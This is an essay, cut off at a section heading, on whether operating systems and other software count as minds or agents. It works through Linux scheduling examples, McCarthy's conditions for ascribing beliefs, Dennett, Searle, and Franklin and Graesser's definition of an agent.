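# Whether Operating Systems and Other Software Count as Minds, and What This Shows About Defining Agency

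## What an operating system does, and what it would mean to call it a mind

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Android or Linux, is the software that controls a computer's hardware and shares processor time, memory and devices among programs. Every other program, such as a web browser or a game, relies on it to start the program, give it memory and pass its requests to the disk or the screen.

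Since the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether software such as an operating system has anything in common with a mind. An operating system keeps records of its own condition, allocates scarce resources, works steadily towards what look like goals, and sometimes gets stuck, as when two processes each wait for the other. People do these things too, and we usually explain this by saying they have minds. Whether the likeness goes deeper depends on what an agent is (roughly, a system that acts in pursuit of goals), what a belief is, and how either relates to consciousness. Much of the argument also depends on small details of how the software works.

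### Processes, schedulers and daemons

A program on a disk does nothing. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook on operating systems (2019), calls it "a lifeless thing". When a user double-clicks an icon, the operating system copies the program's instructions from the disk into memory, sets aside working space, and points the processor at the first instruction. The running program, as the operating system tracks it, is called a process. One program can run as several processes at once, each with its own memory and identifying number.

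An ordinary machine may have hundreds of processes but only a few processors, so the operating system uses time sharing. It runs one process briefly, stops it, saves the contents of the processor's registers (the small stores that hold whatever the processor is working on), then loads another process's saved registers and lets that process continue. It switches so fast that all the programs seem to run together. Older texts call an operating system a "time-sharing system".

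At any moment a process is running, ready to run, or blocked, meaning unable to continue until something else happens. A process that asks for data from a disk stays blocked until the data arrives, and another process uses the processor in the meantime. The operating system's scheduler decides which process runs next and for how long. It follows a policy, a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A scheduler's observations are mostly bookkeeping, such as how much processor time each process has had.

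The scheduler runs only briefly, when a hardware timer goes off or the current process has to wait, and then lets a process run again. Daemons, which are processes that run in the background and act without a user's request, seem to act more on their own. The Linux manual page *daemon(7)* lists the events that can start one: the computer starting up, a timer, a new device, or a change to a file. A print daemon, for instance, may start when someone plugs in a printer or when a document enters the print queue. Another daemon, cron, starts other programs at set times; the example in the COMP15212 Wiki's *Daemons*, a University of Manchester teaching page, is a file backup early each morning. Programmers at MIT took the word in 1963 from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary agent in a physics thought experiment, so people have compared daemons to agents since they first used the name.

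### One scheduling decision

For years Linux used a policy called the Completely Fair Scheduler, which *Scheduling* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020) explains with small worked examples. The scheduler keeps a running total for each process, called its virtual run time, and always picks the ready process with the lowest total. It sets the length of a turn by dividing a fixed period, typically 48 milliseconds, by the number of competing processes.

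Suppose a video player and a file compressor share one processor at equal priority. The player has run for 100 milliseconds and the compressor for 90. The compressor goes next because its total is lower, and its turn lasts 48 ÷ 2 = 24 milliseconds. About once a millisecond, the hardware timer interrupts it so that the operating system can update its total and check whether its turn is over. After 24 milliseconds, the compressor has run for 114 milliseconds and the player is still at 100, so the scheduler switches to the player.

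| Time elapsed | Player's total | Compressor's total | Runs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 ms | 90 ms | Compressor |
| 24 ms | 100 ms | 114 ms | Player |
| 48 ms | 124 ms | 114 ms | Compressor |
| 72 ms | 124 ms | 138 ms | Player |

If the player had been blocked, waiting for the next piece of film from the disk, the scheduler would have left it out of the comparison. With ten processes, the calculation would give turns of 4.8 milliseconds, but the scheduler raises such short turns to a minimum, usually about 6 milliseconds, because each switch takes time.

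Users and administrators can also give some processes larger shares, so "fair" here means in proportion to weights that somebody chose. Each process's turn lasts 48 milliseconds multiplied by its weight and divided by the sum of all the weights. In the textbook's example, weights of 3,121 and 1,024 give turns of about 36 and 12 milliseconds. The favoured process's total then grows a third as fast as the other's, so the scheduler can still pick the process with the lowest total to run next.

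Linux began moving to a different policy in version 6.6. The Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler* defines this policy in terms of lag, the difference between a process's fair share of processor time and the time it has received. In the example, the two processes have used 190 milliseconds between them, so an even share is 95. The compressor is 5 short and the player is 5 over. Only processes with a lag of zero or more may run, so the compressor again goes first. When several processes qualify, the scheduler computes a virtual deadline for each and runs the one with the earliest, which favours programs that ask for short turns because they must respond quickly. A process that had overrun its share could otherwise clear its negative lag by sleeping briefly, so the scheduler reduces that lag gradually while the process sleeps.

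When someone says the scheduler "thinks it's the compressor's turn," they are describing a subtraction and a comparison. Much of the dispute is about whether that makes the remark false or just shorthand for those two operations.

### A thermostat and a payroll program

Two simpler systems serve as comparisons. The first is the thermostat, which John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, made a standard example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is.

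Engineers call this feedback control. The reading controls the furnace, the furnace warms the room, and the warmer room changes the next reading. If someone opens a window, the temperature falls and the heat comes on, although nothing in the device represents windows. The gap between the two switching points keeps the furnace from constantly turning on and off.

Operating systems contain many loops like this. Much like a thermostat, Linux's kswapd daemon starts running when free memory drops below a low threshold and clears space until free memory reaches a higher one. The scheduler works similarly. Each turn changes the totals that determine its next choice, and any imbalance between processes tends to shrink.

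The payroll program comes from *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), in which Franklin and Graesser tried to distinguish software agents from ordinary software. The program reads each employee's hours and rate of pay, works out the wages, writes the payments to a file and stops. What it writes does not normally affect what it reads later. After each run, Franklin and Graesser write, it goes "into a coma, waiting to be called again". They also ask whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would count as an agent under one of the looser definitions then in use.

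A payroll program and a thermostat are useful to compare because they are simple in different ways. The payroll program may contain thousands of lines of tax rules, while the thermostat makes one comparison. The payroll program will therefore rank higher than the thermostat on a test of complexity, but lower on a test of continuous interaction with the surroundings. An operating system is complex and interacts continuously with its surroundings, so it would do well on both tests.

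### Four questions inside the word "mind"

Someone who calls a system a mind may be claiming that it is an agent, that it has beliefs and wants, that it is conscious, or that it has moral standing, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake. In people these nearly always occur together, so it is easy to argue for one and conclude another. McCarthy tried to avoid this problem by ascribing mental qualities one at a time, "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind", because, he argued, existing machines had only a few such qualities, which differed from machine to machine.

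A bacterium shows how something could be an agent without having beliefs. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent because it senses its surroundings and acts on them, over time, in pursuit of its own agenda. A reader can accept this and still doubt that a bacterium swimming towards food believes anything about where the food is.

McCarthy was willing to ascribe to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He considered such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person. Ascribing a belief to the thermostat describes its current state and what it will do next. It does not imply that the thermostat is conscious or feels cold, and McCarthy denied that it even believes it has beliefs.

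Showing a gap between consciousness and moral standing requires an imagined case. Suppose a conscious creature experiences only a steady patch of blue, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and never wants the blue to stop or continue. People who think moral standing requires the capacity to suffer or enjoy will say that nothing can go well or badly for this creature, so it has no standing. Others hold that any experience is enough for moral standing. This gap is less secure than the other two because it exists only if one accepts the first view.

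The four also do not form a sequence in which each presupposes the one before it. McCarthy suggested that a program for planning trips might treat books as having "a passive form of knowledge", even though a book does not act. So each question needs its own argument. If an engineer calls an operating system an agent because it moves memory around to keep programs running, she is not committed to any view about whether turning it off harms it.

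### Why the operating system is a useful test case

We can inspect how an operating system works, whereas arguments about the minds of animals and other people are limited by ignorance of the mechanism. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines "of known structure", such as thermostats and operating systems, but most useful for things whose structure is poorly known. In xv6, a small operating system that students study, the main record of a process has twelve fields, including its memory, state, parent process and open files. Anyone can read the code and check whether it stores a goal anywhere. If two people have read it and still disagree about whether the system wants anything, the disagreement isn't due to either of them missing a fact about the code.

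However, someone who knows a program's structure may still be unable to predict what it will do. McCarthy pointed out that a program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe, even with the full listing, and that simulating the program together with its environment might be too slow to help. This is one reason a person repairing a time-sharing system may find it convenient to reason about what the system believes.

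As McCarthy noted, operating systems also often stay in use for many years, during which people who did not write them continually make small changes. A critic who denies that the payroll program is a mind because it runs once and stops needs another reason to deny that the operating system is one.

It also controls other programs by creating, suspending, resuming and killing processes. Its early names included "supervisor" and "master control program" (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020, *Introduction to Operating Systems*), but its control is more limited than these names suggest. Users' commands start most of the programs, somebody chose the scheduling weights, and the operating system needs a hardware timer to reliably take the processor back from a process that never pauses.

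Finally, people already talk about software in mental terms, and experts do it most freely. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, has an entry on this habit, *Anthropomorphization*, with examples such as "The protocol handler got confused" and programs that "are trying" to do things. Textbooks do it too. In *The Abstraction*, the operating system "recognizes" that a process is idle and "decided" not to switch back. According to the Jargon File, programmers talk this way because they see people as machines too, and so see no reason to reserve words like "want" for people, not because they are naive about programs. The entry adds that such talk may also help a programmer distance herself from her own confusion, or be a way of admitting that simple rules can produce behaviour nobody fully understands.

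The habit is weak evidence that software has a mind. The same entry defends saying that a dropped stone "wants" to move towards the centre of the earth, and a way of speaking that also applies to stones cannot tell us which things have minds. The habit does show that people who know exactly how the system works find the vocabulary useful, which a theory of belief ought to explain.

Not every specialist talks like this. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes processes from agents: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster allows that processes can start other processes, run as daemons and end themselves, but says that the concept of a process doesn't include a goal or the value of continuing to run, and that a process's resource limits are set from outside. That seems right about processes, but it settles less about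 the operating system that manages them, whose code contains target shares, deadlines and low-memory marks, and acts to correct deviations from them.

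## Ascribing beliefs and goals to an operating system

An operating system's memory holds records of which programs have run and which are waiting, and its code compares those records with targets. In a 1979 paper, McCarthy asked when it is right to call such records beliefs and such targets goals. Reductionist philosophers of mind start from mental qualities and try to explain them in physical terms. McCarthy worked in the reverse direction, starting from physical systems and asking how to assign mental qualities to them.

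### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy distinguished legitimate ascriptions of belief from useful ones. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person. It is also useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. McCarthy doubted that ascribing beliefs is ever logically required, even for people, but he thought it may be the only brief way to express what we know about a machine's state.

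An ascription must also rule something out to be informative. "The system believes Ann's quota is used up" is informative only because the system could have lacked that belief.

The hardest case for McCarthy is a program whose full code we have, since we could in principle work out its behaviour by simulation and never mention beliefs. He gave six reasons to mention them anyway:

- We usually cannot observe the program's current state directly, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
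- A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or we might not know enough about the program's surroundings to start one.
- Beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish, such as "it never runs a user it believes to be out of quota".
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A repairer can diagnose a false belief, then read only enough code to find out how the machine stores it and what caused it.
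- A difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

All six reasons concern limits on what people can find out, and none implies that the machine has an extra component. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine with the way programmers ignore transistors. He noted that programmers lose nothing by ignoring the circuits, because the values of a program's variables determine what it will do next. But beliefs and goals determine behaviour less completely, so predictions based on them will sometimes fail.

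### Two methods of definition

McCarthy blamed much of the trouble with mental terms on weak methods of definition and proposed two new methods. One is definition relative to an approximate theory, in which a concept has a clear meaning only within a simplified theory of its subject and can't be more precise than that theory.

He illustrated this with two ski instructors. One says a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other blames the student for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. They share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight can vary separately, and the theory gives the question a definite answer without either of them imagining in detail a world in which the student bent his knees.

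The same point has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that in a theory *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1, then *u* is 3, and within the theory it is true that *u* would be 5 if *x* were 2, because we can change *x* and hold *y* and *z* fixed. In the world, whatever raised *x* might also have raised *y*, and then *u* might not have been 5.

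Claims about what an operating system would have done often change one belief and keep the rest, as in "If it hadn't believed her quota was used up, it would have run her program." The computer's memory may not divide into separate beliefs in this way, because one stored number might affect several decisions. A useful concept can therefore seem to be missing from the bits, but McCarthy did not think this was a reason to give it up.

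His other method, second-order structural definition, starts from an assignment B of beliefs to states, where B(s, p) is true if the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. An engineer who knows a particular machine can write such an assignment down. For example, the machine believes the quota is used up when a certain memory location holds zero. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one assignment that would work for every machine in every environment. He instead set conditions for judging whether a proposed assignment is good. The definition is "second-order" because its conditions apply to B as a whole rather than defining belief directly.

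A good assignment of beliefs gives a machine the ones we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. We state these beliefs in sentences of our own language, and the machine need not store anything that resembles those sentences. The table applies McCarthy's conditions, numbered 2.1 to 2.7, to his thermostat, which has three beliefs about the room and one goal.

| Condition | What a good assignment does | The thermostat |
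|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Includes the obvious consequences of the machine's beliefs | It does no reasoning, so there is little to test |
| 2.2 | Changes sensibly and not too fast, through inference, messages or observation | Its beliefs come from observing the temperature |
| 2.3 | Is as consistent as possible | Its beliefs do not conflict |
| 2.4 | Includes goals, and has the machine do what it believes will achieve them | It turns the heat on when it believes the room is too cold |
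| 2.5 | Counts what the machine asserts among its beliefs, unless it has a reason to lie | It sends only commands to the furnace |
| 2.6 | Sometimes includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs | It has none |
| 2.7 | Uses as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour | Three are enough |

The last condition ensures that a stone, which does nothing, gets no beliefs. McCarthy also preferred an assignment of beliefs that fits a whole family of machines. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs fit them all.

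If several assignments pass, McCarthy said, the machine believes whatever all the reasonably good ones agree on. He expected serious rivals to be rare. He compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where nobody proves that a solution is unique but people almost never find two, except in very short messages. The thermostat is something like a very short message, because it allows more than one plausible assignment. Besides the three-belief assignment, McCarthy considered one with a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he could not say which was better.

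### A program that will not run

To show how ascribing beliefs can be useful, McCarthy described a user who complains that a time-sharing system will not run his program. McCarthy's possible diagnoses were that the system may believe that the user doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, that he has exhausted his quota, or that the program needs an unavailable resource. If any of these beliefs is false, the system has a fault. The last two could also be true, in which case the system is working properly and the user needs a larger quota or a smaller program.

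Each diagnosis suggests a test. The user can submit the program again, wait a while, ask for his account balance, or try a program that needs less memory. McCarthy observed that people can often run such tests while knowing very little about how the system works inside. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) gave a similar list and added the explanation that the system has a bug, which uses no mental terms. He wrote that the system's programmer might be able to translate the other explanations into statements about its memory, but that a user usually could not, even one who programs such systems for a living. Looking for a false belief can also show that there isn't one, as when the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot and a plumber found a stuck valve.

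McCarthy's conditions can be used to test the diagnosis that the system thinks a user has just run. Suppose the system records when each user last ran and always picks the waiting user with the earliest time. Because of a programming error, it puts the current time in Ann's record whenever anybody runs. Bob and Carol are also waiting, and one of them always has an earlier time than Ann, so Ann never gets a turn.

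Suppose we assign the system the belief "Ann has just run" whenever her recorded time is very recent, and likewise for the others. We also assign it the goal of running whoever has waited longest. This assignment does best on rationality (2.4), because a system with this belief and goal would pass over Ann. It also does well on consequences (2.1), since the system treats Bob as having waited longer than Ann. If Ann asks when she last ran and the system prints a time from a moment ago, the answer fits the belief (2.5).

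The assignment does worse on how beliefs change (2.2). The system's belief about Bob changes when Bob runs, but it renews its belief about Ann when somebody else runs, which is neither an observation of Ann nor a sensible inference. If the billing records show that Ann has used no processor time all day, the system's beliefs also conflict (2.3). Neither problem rules out ascribing beliefs to the system. McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people, and here a repairer can trace the strange belief directly to the faulty code.

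We can explain what the system does to Ann without ascribing to it any beliefs about its own beliefs (2.6). Operating systems do examine themselves in simple ways. McCarthy mentioned systems that compute a checksum of their own code every few minutes to detect accidental changes, although he thought the programs of his time did little interesting introspection.

The rival explanation that the system dislikes Ann is less economical (2.7). It explains the refusal, but it requires a special attitude to one user and leaves the printed time unexplained. It also leads to worse predictions. If an operator set Ann's recorded time back by an hour, the system would run her program next, which someone who thought it disliked her would not expect.

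The method works on the payroll program too. If it underpays Ann because her record contains last year's rate, a clerk who is told "it thinks she's still on the old rate" knows which record to check. McCarthy's 1983 draft opens with a similar remark, about a machine that thinks a customer is overdrawn because it doesn't yet know about a deposit. So we can ascribe beliefs even to a program that runs once and stops, and that may not be an agent. An operating system differs only in degree, in that it has more beliefs and they help explain more of what it does.

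### Why McCarthy did not ask about minds

By McCarthy's standard, all three systems have some beliefs, but he did not conclude that they have minds. He argued in 1983 that if we define a mind by most of the qualities that people have, we will decide that the machines of the time had no minds and end the inquiry there. We will then lose the help that ordinary psychology could give us in understanding them. He therefore refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

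This does not justify every mental description. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, held that a machine should be ascribed no more mental qualities than its structure and behaviour warrant. He took as his model the remark that a dog wants to go out. The remark does not report a particular thing the dog did, predict exactly what it will do next or describe its nervous system, though it is connected to all three. It also leaves open whether the dog knows that it is a dog. In another draft, McCarthy (1983) wrote that saying "This terminal hates me!" and hitting it is as silly as ever.

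He did not use complexity as his standard either. He found it harder to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars than to thermostats, although cars are more complex, and he suspected the same was true of a computer's hardware without its program.

Mental qualities cannot always be ascribed one at a time, because the same behaviour can fit different pairs of belief and goal. A system that passes over Ann may want to be fair and believe she has just run, or it may know she is waiting and want to keep her out. McCarthy accepted that beliefs and goals may have to be defined together. In Ann's case the stored time shows which explanation is right, but an observer who saw only the refusals would have less evidence.

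### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a similar view eight years earlier. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. The physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would be hopelessly laborious for chess. The design stance predicts from what the machine's parts and program are supposed to do, assuming that they do it. The best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the machine's information and the goal of winning, and expecting the machine to make it.

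Ten years later, Dennett turned this strategy into a theory of belief. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the predictor treats a system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on them. Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

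One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answered that ascribing these beliefs gives us no new power to predict, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

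McCarthy thought his reasons for ascribing beliefs were much like Dennett's, but he wanted criteria for particular beliefs in particular machines, which led him to ascribe beliefs less readily than Dennett did. In his 1971 paper, Dennett treated a rational system as sharing our belief in logical truths. McCarthy replied that a program can use a rule of logic without believing it, since believing it requires some way to represent statements about statements. He also thought that the chess programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

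Dennett judges an ascription by how well it predicts behaviour, whereas McCarthy's B(s, p) ties beliefs to a machine's internal states. McCarthy distrusted purely behavioural definitions because one mental quality can hide another. For example, politeness can stop someone from saying that they think another person is thick-headed. In notes on Dennett's later book *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) added that scientists want more than prediction, since someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly without knowing that energy is conserved.

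The difference matters when something goes wrong. In 1971 Dennett wrote that only the physical stance allows us to predict malfunctions. That is true of a broken wire, but in Ann's case every circuit works and the processor follows its instructions exactly. McCarthy diagnoses the fault by treating the system as still rational and looking for what has misinformed it. Dennett's method also allows for misinformation, but such faults are central to McCarthy's argument that ascribing beliefs is useful.

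### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought such ascriptions were only metaphors. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asked readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs. For Searle, real beliefs have content that can be true or false, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. He said openly that he was asserting, not arguing, that thermostats have none. He held that the study of the mind begins with such facts and that any theory inconsistent with them is false.

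Searle argued that McCarthy's view would be fatal to a science of the mind. Such a science has to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it cannot do so if "the mind is everywhere". The distinction must also lie in the systems themselves, or an observer could choose to count hurricanes as minds and people as mindless. Searle thought we talk about machines as we do because our tools serve our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them. Intentionality is the philosopher's term for the way beliefs and desires are about things.

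Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's later account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three, and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied that he had ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He excluded telephones and light switches, because ascribing beliefs to them is not the best way to express what anyone knows about them. He gave the example of telling a child that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool the device into thinking the room is too hot. The example suggests a principled difference between thermostats and light switches. A thermostat's state is supposed to match the room's temperature and can fail to do so, but nobody can fool a light switch, because it has no reading to get wrong. McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We would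 not need a number system just for 0 and 1, but the system works better if it includes these simplest cases.

This answers the objection that minds would be everywhere, but it does not show that a thermostat believes things in the way people do. McCarthy himself does not ascribe nervous or dogmatic beliefs to it. The remaining dispute is whether a state that lacks nearly everything else we associate with belief should count as a very simple belief or as no belief at all.

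Searle's main argument in the paper concerns programs in general. He imagines a man locked in a room who knows no Chinese but uses rules written in English to answer Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. The answers might pass for a native speaker's, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. If he is right, an operating system doesn't have real beliefs just because its records meet McCarthy's conditions.

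McCarthy agreed that the man does not understand Chinese, but thought that the process he carries out might, if it met certain other conditions. Programmers make the same distinction when they say that the operating system, and not the processor, thinks Ann has just run. Searle had already rejected this kind of answer. He argued that if the man memorised all the rules, the whole system would be inside him and there would still be no understanding. McCarthy accepted this version of the case and gave the same answer. Both therefore held that the man does not understand Chinese, but they disagreed about whether a process can understand something that the person running it does not.

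Dennett concedes more to Searle. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train equally well, so little about its internal state makes it a belief about heat. But suppose we give the thermostat eyes that can spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. As its connections with the world multiply, it suits fewer other jobs, until we can hardly avoid saying that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett saw no point along the way at which real belief begins. An operating system falls somewhere between the simple thermostat and the elaborate one. Its rule for sharing processor time could schedule a tennis court just as well, but the whole system, with its records of memory, files and devices, would be very hard to put to any other use.

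### Is usefulness a fact about the system?

Searle's demand for a distinction in the systems themselves raises a wider worry. A description that helps a puzzled user may be useless to an expert, and it would be odd if whether a machine has beliefs depended on who was describing it. Dennett invited this worry in his first paper by saying that something is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategies for predicting it. In 1981 he wrote that even the cleverest engineers may be unable to think clearly about a time-sharing system without treating it as having beliefs and desires, but that this alone would only show a human weakness. By then he held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

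Dennett defended this with a thought experiment. Martians who can track every particle predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he phones in an order for shares, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. Dennett argued that they would still miss something real, because countless other movements, by the broker or by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

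McCarthy also imagined beings who know the physics of their world. They are robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The robots can know every rule and the grid's starting state, but because they are part of the grid, their simulations of it always run slower than the grid itself. McCarthy believed, without claiming a proof, that they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another to compete or cooperate. The usefulness of ascribing beliefs here depends on a limit that applies to any observer inside the world, however clever.

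Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a more exact test, under which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of ten rows that alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few exceptions, then stating the rule and the exceptions takes far fewer.

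A log of an operating system's decisions would pass the test easily, because someone could replace thousands of entries with the rule "run whoever has the earliest recorded time". But that rule doesn't refer to beliefs, so the test shows that the log has a pattern without showing that the pattern involves belief. The case for belief is stronger if the mental description also covers systems that work differently. "It thinks she has just run" could be true of a system that stores times, one that keeps running totals, or one that moves users to the back of a queue, and no single rule about memory locations covers all three.

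*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* similarly argues that we should explain an animal's behaviour by its desire for food only if no single mechanical explanation covers the same range of behaviour. A simple thermostat and a scheduler that applies one formula both fail this test, because one mechanism accounts for everything each of them does. The goal of keeping memory free is a better candidate for this kind of explanation, because Linux can free memory by dropping cached copies of files, moving data to disk or, as a last resort, killing a process.

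McCarthy's distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions also helps with the worry that ascriptions depend on the observer. Mental terms are less useful to an expert who can repair the system without them, but the system's records and behaviour stay the same, and they fit the assigned beliefs and goals just as well. The ascription still depends partly on observers, because a good assignment is one that agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe. Other writers go further and make agency itself relative to a chosen frame of reference.

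Even an objectively successful ascription doesn't explain why it succeeds. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Rohin Shah pointed out that the stance may have worked in every situation so far without giving us a reason to expect it to work in new ones. For the risks of AI, he thought the reason would have to come from something else, such as the details of the mechanism. jbkjr agreed that predictions for new situations need assumptions about how a system works inside, but kept the stance as an account of what we mean by an agent. A programmer can see in the code of Ann's operating system that the recorded time controls who runs next, and so can say when "it thinks she has just run" will predict correctly and which change to the code would make it fail.

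## Agents defined by sensing, acting and having an agenda

We can use McCarthy's method to attribute beliefs even to a payroll program, so we can't use it to decide which programs are agents. Computer scientists took up that question in the 1990s, when software agents became a popular research topic. Many of their answers depend on how a program interacts with its surroundings, with little reference to what it believes.

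### A definition that every program meets

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. The definition comes from an artificial intelligence textbook that almost 200 colleges and universities used in 1995. People perceive with their eyes and act with their hands, while robots use cameras and motors. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* explains that a program perceives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

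Under this wording, it is hard to find a program that is not an agent. The payroll program reads a file of hours, which counts as perceiving, and writes a file of payments, which counts as acting. It also needs an environment, but if that can mean whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, every program qualifies. Franklin and Graesser made this argument and concluded that anyone who wants to contrast agents with programs must define environment, sensing or acting more narrowly.

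Russell and Norvig would probably have accepted the result. They describe an agent by a table that lists what it does after every possible history of perceptions, and they apply this to a calculator's square-root function, which perceives keystrokes and displays a number. They even treat a clock as a simple agent that perceives nothing. They meant the notion of an agent to be "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The later edition adds that viewing a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" would hardly help anyone understand it. McCarthy said much the same about ascribing beliefs to a thermostat.

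*Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of another textbook, defines an agent even more loosely, as anything that acts in an environment. Its examples include a worm, a corporation and a lamp.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Before offering their own definition of an agent, Franklin and Graesser surveyed those then in use and repeatedly asked whether they would count a payroll program as an agent. Pattie Maes of MIT required an agent to pursue goals in a complex, changing environment, but Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether this excluded the payroll program. The definition in an IBM white paper required an agent to act with some independence for a user or another program. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required an agent to communicate with other agents, so Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very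 primitive language would qualify.

Other definitions would exclude much more. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required an agent to reason about what it perceives. Three researchers at Apple required it to persist and to have a specific purpose, and thought agents were typically much smaller than programs with many functions, which counts against calling an operating system an agent. José Brustoloni required action in the real world, which excludes software altogether. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition, including their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind.

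They noticed that people use "agent" both for someone who acts and for someone who acts in another's place with permission. Since acting for somebody is still acting, they set out to define the first sense. They define an "autonomous agent", which they usually shorten to "agent", by these clauses:

- It is situated in an environment and is part of it. A system can be an agent in one environment and not in another. A robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in the dark.
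- It senses that environment, and nobody else has to feed it input.
- It acts on the environment, and nobody else has to interpret or use its output.
- It does this over time.
- It pursues its own agenda, which may come from evolution or from a designer.
- It acts so as to affect what it will sense in the future.

They sketched some of this mathematically. If *x* is the state of the environment, a sensor returns *s* = *P*(*x*), where *P* picks out the part of *x* that the agent can sense. The next state depends on the agent's action and on everything else. The last clause of the definition then implies that a different action now would lead to a different *s* later.

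Suppose a thermostat reads 18 degrees and turns the heat on. Half an hour later it reads 20 instead of the 17 it would have read with the heat off, so its action has changed what it senses. A payroll program reads that Ann worked 40 hours at £20 an hour and writes a payment of £800. Writing £700 by mistake would not change the hours it reads in next week's file, which would still be the hours Ann works that week.

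### Two tests for the payroll program

Franklin and Graesser did not count the payroll program as an agent because its output does not feed back into its input and it does not keep running. They thought one or both of these reasons would also exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly we describe the environment.

Whether a payroll program passes the feedback test depends partly on where the program ends and its environment begins. Many payroll programs keep a running total of each employee's pay for the year, because the tax depends on it, so in June the program reads a number that it wrote in May. If the file of totals is part of the program, the program is only reading its own memory. If the file is part of the environment, the program is sensing the result of its own action, and it passes. The program's output can also affect its later input through people, since an employee who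 isn't paid may stop coming to work, which changes the hours the program reads.

The words "so as to" help with the second of these cases. A thermostat does its job by changing the temperature it senses, whereas the payroll program does not pay Ann in order to change her hours. But the feedback test then depends on the purpose of the action, which the clause about an agenda is supposed to cover.

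The test of continuity also needs a generous reading, because neither a scheduler nor a thermostat would pass if an agent had to be busy at every moment. A scheduler runs for a tiny fraction of each second, and a thermostat may go for hours without switching anything. Unlike the payroll program, however, both stay ready to respond without anyone starting them again.

Researchers now apply something like the feedback test to programs built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *AgentFlow* (2026) distinguishes agents from chat programs, which mainly produce text, by a loop in which the model's outputs can influence what it observes next. *AgentStepper* (2026) notes that some writers call any program that uses a language model an agent, but it requires the model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous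 AI Agent System* (2026) applies the term to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. That includes a component that answers one prompt and stops, even though Franklin and Graesser excluded the payroll program because it runs once and its output does not normally affect what it senses later.

### A spell checker, a bacterium and Sumpy

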